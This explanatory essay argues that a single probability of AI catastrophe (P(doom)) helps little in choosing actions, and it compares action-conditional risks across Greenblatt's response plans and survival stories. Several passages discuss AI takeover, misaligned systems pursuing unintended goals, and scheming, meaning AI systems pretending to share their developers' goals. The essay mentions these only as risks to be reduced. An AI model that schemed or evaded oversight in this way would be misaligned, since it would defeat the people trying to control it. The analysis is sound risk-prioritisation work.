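# Why an overall probability of AI catastrophe says little about which actions to take

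## What the number measures and what a choice needs

P(doom) is a person's overall probability that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) leads to an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. It is a subjective probability, so it expresses how strongly that person expects a catastrophe. Researchers ask each other for the figure, journalists ask the heads of AI companies for it, and in September 2026 it reached a much wider public. A person who gives 20% thinks a catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* warns against reading the number as the chance that a catastrophe is already unavoidable, though the word "doom" suggests that meaning.

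One objection to relying on an overall probability of AI catastrophe is that it mostly can't help a funder decide what to fund, a researcher pick a project or an official weigh a policy. On this view, choosing between actions requires knowing how much each would raise or lower the risk, and what would have to be given up for it.

### What counts as doom

Even the short definitions written for newcomers differ. ABC News' *AI's dark in-joke* (2023) described P(doom) as a best guess at the likelihood that AI turns on humanity, either of its own volition or because someone deploys it against us. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) defines it more broadly as the probability that AI causes "an existential catastrophe or doomsday scenario". *AI p(doom) Debate Ranges From Superintelligence to Human Extinction* (Crouse, 2025) defines it as the estimated probability of a species-wide catastrophe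 resulting from advanced AI. A slow loss of human control without any attack by machines could fit Axios' definition, but probably not ABC's.

Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, made this ambiguity his first complaint against the term. Among the things he had seen people mean by it are:

- the probability that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years;
- the probability that AI kills us within 80 to 200 years;
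- the probability that we die shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work), given that someone does build it.

One set of beliefs can produce different answers to these questions. Suppose a person thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, and that if it arrives there is a 50% chance that everyone dies soon after. Her answer to the last question is 50%. Her answer to the ten-year question is at most about 10%, leaving aside deaths from lesser AI. If she also thinks AGI is nearly certain to arrive eventually, her long-run figure is close to 50%. As King points out, disagreements about these figures also have different sources. Two people can differ on the ten-year figure because they disagree about whether large language models can ever become AGI, even if they agree on how hard it would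 be to give a superintelligent system safe goals.

The number can refer to different events as well as different time spans. A reader commenting under King's essay imagined a conversation between Alice and Bob, who both think AI is very likely to take power away from humans and fairly unlikely to kill everyone. Alice says 90% because she counts the loss of power as doom, while Bob says 5% because he counts only extinction. Alice wrongly concludes that Bob thinks a loss of power is improbable. Another reader asked whether the number should include catastrophes unrelated to AI, and King acknowledged that this was another way for people to misunderstand each other.

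In April 2023, Paul Christiano dealt with the problem by giving several numbers. He is an alignment researcher, someone who works on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He put the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%, and the chances of human extinction and of an AI takeover at about 20% each, with some overlap between them. Someone could fairly cite either 20% or 50% as his "P(doom)".

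### From a sceptic's comment to the news

The earliest known use of the term "p(doom)" is in a comment the programmer Tim Tyler posted on 25 May 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the early debate about AI risk took place. He wondered why people had "so consistently overestimated" p(doom), and suggested that predictions of doom attract attention. In 2010 he used the term again, advising readers not to consult an organisation about p(DOOM) if it wanted their money to save the world.

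It next turns up in a discussion among alignment researchers late in 2021. Rohin Shah, who wrote summaries of the field's research for the Alignment Newsletter, was talking with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the most pessimistic voices in the field. MIRI's index of these conversations dates theirs to 6–14 November. On the first day they were working through a story in which an AI system starts manipulating people while still in training. Shah remarked that whether its programmers would worry at that point was "potentially cruxy for p(doom)", meaning that a disagreement about the total might hang on it. The log, which MIRI published in March 2022 as *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, contains no explanation of the term and no request for one, so it was presumably familiar to both of them. It is unclear whether the phrase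 had travelled from Tyler's comments or whether somebody had coined it a second time. (Yudkowsky has himself complained about the number in public.)

The term "p(doom)" came into public use after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. By July 2023, ABC News was reporting that AI experts had begun asking one another "What's your p(doom)?", partly as a dark joke. Attention jumped the most in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public warning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely put the odds of human extinction at "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher".

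The figures in circulation that year ranged from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. The computer scientist Yann LeCun had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity below 0.01%, lower than the chance of an asteroid doing so. Roman Yampolskiy, another computer scientist, had put it at 99.9% or more within a hundred years.

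### The rule for comparing actions

Even if everybody agreed on one definition of catastrophe and one time span, and a funder trusted her own probability estimate, she would still have to decide what to fund. The usual rule is to prefer the action with the higher expected value. An action's expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability given that action, minus the action's cost.

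In the simplest case there are two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe. Write $r_A$ for the probability of catastrophe if she takes action A. This is the action-conditional risk. Write $V$ for how much better a future without the catastrophe is than one with it, and $c_A$ for the cost of A in the same units. Setting the value of catastrophe at zero, the expected value of A is $(1 - r_A)V - c_A$, and likewise for B. Subtract one from the other:

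$$EV(A) - EV(B) = (r_B - r_A)\,V - (c_A - c_B)$$

Only differences between the two actions are left, multiplied by the stakes. Her P(doom) is some average of the risks under the various things she expects people to do, and it has no place of its own in the formula. (The formula does assume that $V$ is the same whichever action she takes. How large $V$ is depends partly on background risk, the risk of catastrophe that remains, from other causes or at later times, whatever the action does.)

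Suppose the funder believes the risk of human extinction from AI is 40%, and two projects cost the same. The first would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, to 39.9%, and the second by 0.01 points, to 39.99%. Counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today, the first project saves eight million lives in expectation and the second 800,000. The first is ten times better, and it would still be ten times better if she had started from 4% or 90%, with the same two cuts. Refining the 40% estimate would therefore not help her make this choice. In decision theory, the value of information (the expected gain from learning something before choosing) is zero if no answer would change what she does.

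The example states each cut in percentage points, which is an absolute reduction. People often state cuts as a fraction of the existing risk instead, which is a relative reduction. Going from 20% to 10% and going from 2% to 1% both halve the risk, but the first cuts it by ten points and the second by one. If the funder knows the relative reductions rather than the absolute ones, the total risk affects the expected number of lives saved. The first project removes a quarter of one percent of a 40% risk. If it would remove the same fraction of a 4% risk, the cut shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01 points, and the expected lives saved shrink from eight million to 800,000. The second project's benefit shrinks by the same factor, so the first is still ten times better, but both compare less well with a different use of the money, such as preventing malaria.

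A real disagreement about what to fund tends to look more like an exchange from that same day in November 2021, when Shah and Yudkowsky discussed whether AI tools could help researchers see what goes on inside neural networks. Yudkowsky said he could produce any number of ideas for this. At the usual success rate of 5%, testing 60 might yield three that worked. He expected those three to make no difference to survival, because researchers would have better evidence that their systems were planning to kill them but still no way to stop the systems. Shah answered that one of his proposals did aim to change the system, by using AI assistants to search for inputs on which it behaves badly and then training it on those inputs. Yudkowsky was far more pessimistic than Shah overall, but a funder would learn more from this exchange than from their two probabilities of catastrophe, because it concerns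 the marginal effect, which is how much one more unit of effort or money changes that probability.

Estimates of that effect commonly start from three quantities, which people in the effective altruism movement use to compare problems.

- Scale is how much good would come from solving the whole problem.
- Tractability is the share of the problem that a given proportional increase in resources would solve.
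- Neglectedness is how few resources the problem already gets, and so how large a proportional increase one more unit makes. An extra million dollars is a 10% increase for a field that spends ten million a year and a 0.1% increase for one that spends a billion.

Multiplying a problem's scale, tractability and neglectedness gives the good that one more unit of resources does. P(doom) affects scale, since a more likely catastrophe is a bigger problem. It doesn't measure whether anyone has a workable idea or how many people are already trying it.

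A choice also depends on whether the action lowers or raises the risk on balance. A technique that makes AI systems easier to control may also make them more useful and so speed up their development. A high overall probability of catastrophe is no evidence about which effect is larger.

### How far the claim goes

Knowing the overall probability therefore gives little help in deciding which action to take. It can still help in the case of relative reductions above, and some people hold that its order of magnitude matters even if a more precise estimate doesn't.

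King's complaint is different. He wants people to drop the term because it is ambiguous, puts off general audiences and has become a badge of group membership. With listeners who understand probability, he recommends describing exactly which class of future events one means. That is good advice, but a funder who followed it would know precisely what her 40% was a probability of and still be no closer to choosing between the two projects. A suggestion from a commenter on his essay is closer to what she needs. The commenter would sort outcomes into a few coarse grades of likelihood and separately estimate how much one's own actions will change things. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay makes the related point that explaining how a development raises or lowers a source of risk is more persuasive than adjusting an arbitrary-seeming total.

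The claim doesn't imply that the risk is low. Someone who puts the risk at 90% can accept it as easily as someone who puts it at 1%, and both should prefer the 0.1-point project. If anything, the arithmetic is a reason not to be complacent, since a tenth of a percentage point was worth eight million lives.

It also does not imply that such probabilities are meaningless, though many people think they are. King reports that effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, often call P(doom) a made-up number. He thinks they would not hold everyday statements of probability to the same standard. There are better versions of the objection. Axios states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. The same Forum comment points out that forecasts about sport or markets come with a record of similar events and a penalty for overconfidence, whereas people who say the world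 underrates doom do not expect to survive if they are right, and are asking for resources now. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives the hypothetical example of cardiologists who look at the same scans and put the chance of heart failure at 0.1% and at 99%, a disagreement that would make most of us start to doubt them.

The analogy is a little unfair, because the cardiologists are all answering one question about one patient, while people who give P(doom) figures are answering several questions over several time spans. But that can't explain the whole spread. LeCun and Yampolskiy were both talking about AI wiping out humanity, and a difference in time span could hardly explain the gap between below 0.01% and 99.9%. At least one of them is badly wrong. This is a good reason not to rely on any single person's overall probability, but it doesn't show that such a probability has no meaning.

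A reader of King's essay argued that if an estimate might be off by a factor of ten either way, almost any P(doom) is compatible with anything from 0 to 100%. Someone replied that the factor of ten should apply to the odds, which are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Ten times lower is 1 to 90, or about 1%, and ten times higher is 10 to 9, or a little over 50%. The reader answered that a range from 1% to 50% is still not very informative. That is true of the range as a forecast, but it hardly matters for the funder choosing between her two projects, because cutting the probability by 0.1 points is better than cutting it by 0.01 points everywhere in that range.

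She still needs to know how much each project would cut the probability of catastrophe, and each cut is a difference between two such probabilities. If these probabilities meant nothing, she couldn't call one project better than the other. The cuts may also be as hard to estimate as the 40% was.

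## Ask what the probability assumes people will do

The funder's 40% already contains a guess about how other people will respond to the danger. Governments might agree to slow AI development, one company might pull ahead and spend its lead on safety work, or everybody might race. She presumably thinks a catastrophe is likelier in some of these cases than in others, and her overall probability averages over all of them. Write $p_i$ for the probability that people respond in way $i$, and $r_i$ for the probability of catastrophe if they do. Then

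$$P(\text{doom}) = \sum_i p_i\, r_i$$

Each $r_i$ is an action-conditional risk, but a government, a company or most of the world takes the action instead of her. The $p_i$ are mainly political forecasts, while the $r_i$ depend largely on how hard it is to make powerful AI safe. People who share only their overall probabilities can't tell which of the two they disagree about.

Some estimates depend heavily on political assumptions. *In partial defence of p(doom)* puts the chance that AI kills everyone at around 80%. Most of the other 20% comes from the possibility that the US government stops anyone in the world from creating superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until people know how to do it safely. A critic of the term P(doom) wrote in 2026 about meeting people whose estimate is low because they feel sure humanity isn't stupid enough to rush ahead.

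These two kinds of people could hold identical views about the technology. Suppose both put the chance of catastrophe at 95% if nobody restrains development and 5% if governments halt it in time. The pessimist thinks governments have a one-in-six chance of halting it, so her total is 80%. The optimist thinks they have a five-in-six chance, so his total is 20%. Both should agree that raising the chance of a timely halt by one percentage point would cut the risk by 0.9 points. They may still disagree about how hard it is to raise that chance, but a funder couldn't learn that from their totals.

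### Five plans and one total

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has given numbers for this sort of breakdown. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five levels of response to the risk that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend, ordered from the most political will to the least.

- Plan A requires strong international cooperation. It provides about ten years for extensive safety work while AI capabilities grow slowly and under control.
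- Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years of lead time, which developers use for safety.
- Under Plan C, the leading AI company has a lead of two to nine months and spends it on misalignment. It aims to hand the work over to AI systems quickly, even if the handover is "janky".
- Under Plan D, the company's leadership shows little interest. A small internal team with limited computing power tries to get safety research out of the AI systems and to prepare a handover that is plausibly safe.
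- Plan E is close to no dedicated effort at all, so the useful thing left to do is to build political will.

Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. A takeover need not kill everyone, so a total built from these figures is a probability of takeover and not of extinction. If somebody managed to move one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A, the total would fall by

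$$0.01 \times (0.75 - 0.07) = 0.0068$$

or 0.68 percentage points. To work this out, nobody needs to know what the total was beforehand, or how likely the three plans in between are.

Very different expectations can also produce the same total. Suppose the only options are Plan A, Plan E and a middle plan with an invented risk of 41%, halfway between the risks of the other two. Ana is certain that the middle plan will happen, so her total is 41%. Ben thinks the middle plan won't happen and that Plans A and E are equally likely, so his total is also 41%. The amount of good the same three projects would do differs greatly between their views.

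| Project | Fall in Ana's total | Fall in Ben's total |
|---|---|---|
| Research that cuts the risk under the middle plan by 10 points | 10 points | none |
| Research that cuts the risk under Plan E by 10 points | none | 5 points |
| A campaign that makes Plan A one point likelier | 0.34 points | 0.68 points |

The campaign does twice as much on Ben's view because it draws probability away from Plan E, where on Ana's it can only draw it from the middle plan. For small changes, the general rule is

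$$\Delta P \approx \sum_i r_i\,\Delta p_i + \sum_i p_i\,\Delta r_i$$

The first sum covers work that changes how people respond, and the value of that work depends on how much the risk differs between responses. The second covers work that makes a given response safer, which is worth more when that response is more likely. Greenblatt recommends putting most effort into advancing Plans C and D, which gives the staff and leaders of AI companies a central role. He bases this on the likelihood and risk of each plan, and nobody could have worked it out from his overall probability of takeover alone.

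The conditional figures are also disputable. Greenblatt and the forecasters who wrote AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, have since published a full version of Plan A, which *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* presents as their positive vision. People who favour such a plan usually expect a good chance of success if humanity makes a reasonable attempt at it. Sceptics expect it to go badly by default, because they think almost everyone underestimates the hard parts of the problem. If the risk under Plan A were 60%, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower the overall risk by only 0.15 points. One participant in that debate has proposed surveying respected thinkers on how the chance of success changes with the years of lead time that developers spend on safety. That would be far more useful to an official than a survey of their overall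 probabilities.

The 0.68 also depends on the assumption that strong cooperation causes the whole gap between 7% and 75%. But governments might cooperate strongly because AI systems have already given unmistakable warnings, or because their leaders are unusually competent. The warnings or the leaders would then account for part of the gap, and a campaign that secured the treaty without them would reduce the risk by less than 0.68.

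Stating the condition clearly takes care. Christiano, whose April 2023 estimates included a 22% chance of AI takeover with realistic efforts to prevent it, first told a reader that the chance without any effort was perhaps 50%. He then narrowed the comparison to takeover by AI systems that humans build, and gave 50% without effort and 15% overall. If the lack of effort continued indefinitely, he thought the chance was more likely to be 80–90%. He also doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent condition, since nobody can cleanly separate government policy from the voluntary measures a company would take anyway.

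The reader's 95% was actually the chance of takeover given that whatever people tried turned out to be insufficient. No official can use a number like that to pick a policy, because it assumes the policy will fail. People also often quote a P(doom) while assuming, without saying so, that the world won't react, so their figure is closer to the risk under Plan E than to an average over the plans.

### "You want action-conditional doom"

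*Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces a thread in which Yudkowsky asks people to stop trading the number. He wrote that he had spent two decades yelling at people to stop swapping made-up "AI timelines" (guesses about when advanced AI will arrive), and just as they seemed to be listening, they took up P(doom), which he thinks fills the same psychological need. His first objection is that "you want action-conditional doom", meaning the probability of catastrophe given a particular action. His second is that people with the same number may have wildly different models of the world, as Ana and Ben do.

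The other three are about the people who give the number. Yudkowsky regards these estimates as rough log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), and thinks that forcing intuitions into that form may harm a person's mind. He also thinks most people lack the basic training in calibration and prediction markets needed to express such a number meaningfully. (A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.) Finally, he compares the number's social role to that of an astrological sign, and thinks this role doesn't help anyone think calmly about the factual questions that should come first.

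His objections about intuition and training also apply to action-conditional numbers. If most people can't meaningfully state one probability of catastrophe, they won't do any better when asked for one under each of five plans. A commenter on the thread replied that numbers are obviously clearer, and that a person who states several can check them against each other. Breaking up a total does make that check possible. For example, someone who says 20% overall, but also says that Plan E is more likely than not and carries a 75% risk, has contradicted herself, because Plan E alone would contribute more than 37%.

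A second commenter was less convinced that a single figure is clear. Two people who each report that the average of some set of numbers is seven will probably assume they agree, though their sets may have no number in common. Before exchanging averages, they at least realized they had no information about each other's data.

Yudkowsky and the commenter Orthonormal also disagreed about whether Yudkowsky had started the habit himself. Orthonormal called P(doom) a predictable outgrowth of *Death with Dignity*, an April Fools' post in which Yudkowsky described humanity's remote chances in terms of log-odds. Yudkowsky answered that he had urged people to *change* those log-odds and had never offered an absolute figure. Whether or not his post started the habit, he is right to distinguish changing the odds from stating them.

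### The minimum policy that would prevent extinction

Yudkowsky suggested that people who want to exchange something informative should ask a different question, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" The answer has to mention something people could do, which makes it more useful to an official than a percentage.

One reader who answered this question believes that superintelligence is a short step from AGI and that nobody can reliably control it. If AGI needs models many times larger than today's, the reader's minimum policy is a permanent global halt that China and the United States enforce jointly. If a training run costing less than $50 million could produce AGI, possibly no policy would be enough. The reader's choice of policy therefore depends on the cost of a training run, but the reader could have given a P(doom) without mentioning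 that cost.

The question has serious faults too. The commenter 1a3orn asked whose policy Yudkowsky meant. It could be a treaty at the United Nations, a rule from US regulators, or a plan that somehow enters the heads of the top twenty people at the top twenty labs. These differ greatly in what they could achieve and who could bring them about. 1a3orn also asked why there should be only one policy, when several that are insufficient alone might be sufficient together. Someone replied, reasonably, that "X and Y" is also a policy. The answer, like P(doom), also depends on a person's overall view of how AI will develop, so two people who compare policies may still not learn where their views differ. 1a3orn thought the question might work better as a way to build a coalition.

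The phrase "necessary and sufficient" is also awkward. If either a treaty or a halt by one country would be enough on its own, neither is necessary. It would make more sense to ask for a minimal sufficient policy.

Another commenter objected that the question treats prevention as all or nothing, when any policy leaves some probability of extinction. People in the thread could not settle whether Yudkowsky wanted a policy that got the risk to 50%, 10%, 1%, or zero. One suggested that a policy should bring the risk from AI to around the background risk of nuclear war. Another remembered Yudkowsky saying he would take any solution that left a 50% chance of doom or less, but couldn't find the source. A policy that met the 50% standard might fall far short of the stricter one.

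Defenders of the question found the objection pedantic. If someone asks what it would take to fix a door, the useful answer is that the hinge is broken, and it doesn't help to insist that a new hinge has only some probability of working. They thought the point of the question was to get people talking about mechanisms. A critic replied that doors are vastly easier than the future. Suppose somebody in 1920 had asked for the minimum policy that would prevent Germany from invading France in the next fifty years. No policy could guarantee that, so the critic would rather have asked which policies best supported peace between the two countries, and how. People answering that question would still have to discuss mechanisms, but they wouldn't have to pretend to be certain, and they could help an official choose between two imperfect policies by judging how much each would help.

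Some people who dislike the replacement question don't object to asking for a probability. One commenter called "What's your P(AI takeover)?" a totally reasonable question and thought it would be crazy to discuss takeover risk without ever giving a bottom-line estimate. But the commenter thought timelines were more important to discuss because they bear more directly on decisions, whereas the takeover probability is derived from the variables that decisions depend on. To estimate that probability, someone first has to work out how hard misalignment is to fix, how much lead time there will be and what the developers will do with it. Those estimates are already enough to choose an action, and combining them into a single probability loses some of the information.

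In a practical version of this view from the thread, the most valuable estimates are mostly of how likely a bad outcome is, given particular facts about misalignment and a particular strategy for reducing the risk. One such fact is whether AI systems are scheming, meaning that they pretend to share their developers' goals while working towards other ones. To decide whether to prepare for worlds like Greenblatt's Plan A or his Plan D, a researcher might estimate how her work would change the probability of takeover in each.

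For people who won't go that far, *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* also proposes a cruder split between the risk of building superintelligence soon, with present techniques and under present conditions, and the risk all things considered. The first mostly reflects how hard the problem is, and the difference between the two reflects how well a person expects humanity to handle it. An objector pointed out that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, so the first figure could drastically overstate the danger. The objector added that other people would keep quoting it as a forecast. Both complaints are fair, though labeling the figure would deal with the misquoting.

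### Four ways to survive

*In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends that people who already know the basic arguments skip the probability and discuss how the world survives. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne classify the ways this could happen. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and each can fail in two main ways.

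In a technical plateau, nobody ever builds extremely powerful AI systems because the science proves too hard. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. If such systems are built, humanity may survive through alignment, because the systems' goals don't lead them to destroy us, or through oversight, because people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would. "Survival" here means that over a few thousand years humanity avoids extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. This definition allows AI systems to have political control, provided that people keep a good deal of freedom in their own lives.

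What a person should do depends on which of these she finds most plausible. If a technical plateau is coming, nobody needs to prevent doom, and safety researchers should turn to lesser harms such as misinformation. If the hope is alignment, there is more reason to do technical research on the goals of AI systems. Cappelen and colleagues think there may also be more reason to treat the systems well and even grant them rights, since systems that people try to dominate might become rivals. If the hope is oversight, people should build tools that catch and disable misaligned systems, and try very hard to prevent accidents.

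The recommendation for a cultural plateau is surprising because it partly conflicts with preventing accidents. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI system in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, so nobody is alarmed and development continues. In 2040 a more powerful system gets past that technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, governments might have banned further development. They suggest preparing to use any accident or near-accident to win support for a ban, but they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing one may hardly affect the chance of a ban and the accident itself does harm. They also think that somebody who expects an accident to save humanity by prompting a ban has some reason to prefer liability after the fact to licensing in advance. The argument is weaker if accidents seldom lead to bans,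 and cars remain legal although they kill more than a million people a year.

All four stories feed into one P(doom). Humanity is destroyed only if every one of them fails, so Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances of failure, taking each on the assumption that the previous ones have already failed. One of their imaginary characters, an "alignment fan", gives a technical plateau a 10% chance of success, a ban 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40%. Her P(doom) is

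$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.216$$

or 21.6%. Now rearrange her numbers. A second person gives a technical plateau 50%, a ban 40%, alignment 10% and oversight 20%. He multiplies the same four numbers in a different order, so his P(doom) is 21.6% as well.

They should still value projects differently. If work on alignment raises its chance of success by one point, the alignment fan's total falls by about 0.43 points and his by 0.24. If a campaign makes a ban one point likelier to succeed, her total falls by 0.27 points and his by 0.36. At equal cost she should fund alignment and he should fund the campaign. (This assumes that each project leaves the other stories alone, which the example of the city gives some reason to doubt.)

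### Is the number fatalistic?

The 2026 critic also argues that an unconditional probability hides people's power over the outcome. An observer could sensibly estimate the chance that someone will say "Zimbabwe" aloud in the next sixty seconds, but that person should just decide whether to say it. Similarly, forecasting doom suggests that the forecaster is only an observer, when the people discussing it can often affect what happens.

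The critic also thinks that stating such a forecast can help make it come true. A husband who tells his wife there is an 8% chance they'll divorce within five years may lead her to doubt his commitment. She replies that she thinks it's 14%, he starts to doubt her commitment, and their estimates keep rising. When the heads of AI companies say they don't expect their rivals to slow down, their rivals take this to mean that those companies don't intend to slow down either. In the earlier example with totals of 80% and 20%, each forecast might come true if everybody believed it, since governments that expect a race will join it and governments that expect restraint may hold back. In that case, nobody could work out the right forecast without first asking what people were going to do.

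The obvious objection is that hardly anyone has this sort of power. One person told the critic that choosing the best rather than the worst of their future options would probably change P(doom) by less than 0.01 percentage points. Their estimate is therefore almost the same however they behave, and they can state it without pretending to be powerless. Another reader had been refusing to give a figure because it depended on his own actions. When somebody asked whether he really thought he could change the chance of the world ending by more than a couple of percent, he admitted that this was a pretty good reply.

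He could still say that his decisions are correlated with those of many similar people, as a voter's are, so that together they shift the outcome a great deal. Others in the discussion doubted that such correlations are common. A comment under *Stop talking about p(doom)* makes the safer claim that the probability depends on our collective response and could rise or fall quite dramatically with it. That can be true even if no single person has any noticeable influence.

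People can also be gloomy about the odds and still try hard. One reader gave the example of a high school football captain whose team has to play top professionals. He should look for any strategy that might work, even though he would be a fool to expect to win. So a high P(doom) doesn't commit anyone to giving up, although people who hear one may take it that way.

The objection that the funder has little influence does support using the number as a forecast. If her choices can change the total by only 0.01 percentage points, then 40% is about equally accurate whether she chooses well or badly. But for the same reason, it can't help her choose. She needs to know which choice lowers the probability by those 0.01 points, a reduction worth 800,000 lives in the earlier example.

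An overall probability fails even as a forecast for someone with the power to change the outcome. Suppose a head of government could bring about Plan A by signing a treaty, and that refusing would lead to Plan E. An adviser who thinks she is equally likely to sign or refuse will report a 41% risk of takeover. On Greenblatt's figures, the risk is 7% if she signs and 75% if she doesn't.

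## Estimate how much one more unit of effort changes the risk

Hardly anyone is in that head of government's position. A funder with a million dollars, or a researcher with one career, can change the probability of catastrophe only slightly and will never observe by how much. They have to estimate the marginal effect from quantities they can count or at least guess at.

### The three-factor formula

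Written out as fractions, scale times tractability times neglectedness gives:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{share solved}} \times \frac{\text{share solved}}{\text{proportional increase in resources}} \times \frac{\text{proportional increase in resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

Suppose that curing a disease completely would save a million lives, and that doubling its $100 million research budget would solve 10% of the problem. An extra $1 million is a 1% increase, which at that rate would solve 0.1% of the problem and save 1,000 lives.

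The formula grew out of a foundation's efforts to decide where to start. In May 2012, Karnofsky wrote in *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes* that his team wanted to look across all its options before exploring any one cause in depth. The team later became Open Philanthropy and is now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's criteria were qualitative. Importance meant how many individuals an issue affects and how deeply, and neglectedness meant preferring, other things equal, causes that other philanthropists overlook. By 2014, several people in effective altruism were naming some version of the same three criteria.

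A mathematical reading followed in December 2014. Cotton-Barratt, in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, derived a formula for the expected benefit of a dollar of research when nobody knows how hard the problem is, and it gives tractability a more exact meaning. A simple case shows how. Suppose a researcher thinks a problem is as likely to need between 10 and 20 million dollars as between 20 and 40 million, or between 40 and 80 million. Write $k$ for the chance that the next doubling of total spending solves it, and $R$ for what funders have spent so far. The next dollar then solves it with a probability of about

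$$\frac{k}{R \ln 2}$$

Here $k$ corresponds to tractability and $1/R$ to neglectedness. In February 2017, 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, adopted a similar definition. It replaced a qualitative score for "solvability" with the expected percentage of the problem that doubling resources would solve.

### Where P(doom) goes in the formula

Solving the whole problem of AI risk would remove the whole probability of catastrophe. Its scale is therefore $P(\text{doom}) \times V$, where $V$ again stands for the stakes. With $T$ for tractability and $R$ for the resources already at work, the good done by one more unit is

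$$P(\text{doom}) \times V \times T \times \frac{1}{R}$$

For two projects that work on the same risk, the ratio of their benefits is $(T_1/R_1)/(T_2/R_2)$. Both P(doom) and $V$ have cancelled.

Projects often work on different parts of the risk, so a funder choosing between two of them needs to know the relative size of each part. The larger part can still be the worse choice if many people already work on it. According to 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, while for many other risks the number is in the tens. Its list of dangers includes dictators or others using AI to concentrate power. Apart from the 1,000, the figures in this comparison are invented.

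| | Loss of control to AI | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a 20% total risk | 16 points | 4 points |
| People already working on it | 1,000 | 50 |
| Share that a doubling of effort would solve | 5% | 5% |
| Increase from one more person | 0.1% | 2% |
| Resulting cut in the risk | 8 in a million | 40 in a million |

The smaller danger wins by a factor of five, and it would still do so if the total were 2% with the same four-to-one split. The funder should change her mind if she learns that a doubling of effort would solve less than 1% of the smaller problem. (All this assumes that a given effort removes the same fraction of the risk at any starting level, which can fail when the total mixes easy and hard cases.)

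### How the factors mislead

Because the terms cancel, the formula is true of every problem. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* calls this bare version "assumption-free" and points out that it isn't informative about the prospects for future work on its own. Predicting anything requires adding an assumption about returns, for example that each doubling of resources achieves the same amount. Defenders of the split reply that three separate terms are easier to estimate and check than the good done by $1,000 is to guess directly. That seems right for neglectedness, since anyone can try to count the people in a field.

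But this can also lead people to rely too much on neglectedness. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives it too much weight. The usual reason for favouring neglected problems is diminishing returns, because the first people to work on a problem take the best opportunities. The amount already spent is only a proxy for how far returns have diminished. Two problems that have each received $50 look equally neglected, but if one needs $100 in total and the other needs $200, the first is halfway to a solution and the second only a quarter of the way. A problem may also be neglected for a good reason. Ageing causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health, but few researchers try to prevent it, partly because many scientists think prevention would be very hard.

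Neglectedness is a misleading proxy for the value of extra effort when returns increase. If a campaign for an AI treaty achieves nothing until it has 1,000 organisers and then succeeds, the tenth organiser makes no difference, despite joining when the cause is far more neglected than it is for the thousandth. The formula still holds, because tractability is zero far below the threshold and enormous just below it, but somebody who assumed that tractability is roughly the same everywhere would miss this. 80,000 Hours thinks diminishing returns are the norm for whole problems, and that increasing returns are more common inside a single organisation.

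Many people assume that tractability varies little. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* estimates that it spans two or three orders of magnitude, compared with eight for scale and six for neglectedness in the scores that 80,000 Hours uses. If each doubling of resources produces the same amount of progress on a problem, one that is ten times less tractable than normal needs ten doublings (about a thousand times the resources) to match the progress from one doubling on a normal problem, and few problems seem that intractable.

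Lizka, in *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, finds the argument sound but shows how people can abuse it. (ITN stands for importance, tractability and neglectedness, and a BOTEC is a back-of-the-envelope calculation.) For example, someone assessing a programme to vaccinate 100 people could redefine the problem to include another 100,000 people in a war zone who are extremely hard to reach. Scale goes up a thousandfold. Neglectedness hardly changes, because almost nobody is spending money on the new group. An estimator who believes that tractability varies only within a narrow range lowers it by at most a factor of 100. The programme now looks at least ten times better, though the money will still vaccinate the same 100 people.

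The same mistake is easy to make with broad AI problems. Success at "preparing for the intelligence explosion" (a period in which AI systems rapidly speed up their own development) might include dividing the resources of other galaxies fairly, and nobody has a plan for that. There can also be a limit to how much of a problem one approach can solve. Lizka thinks that no amount of technical alignment research could bring the danger from rogue AI close to zero. If so, doubling the effort can solve only a share of the part that such research can address.

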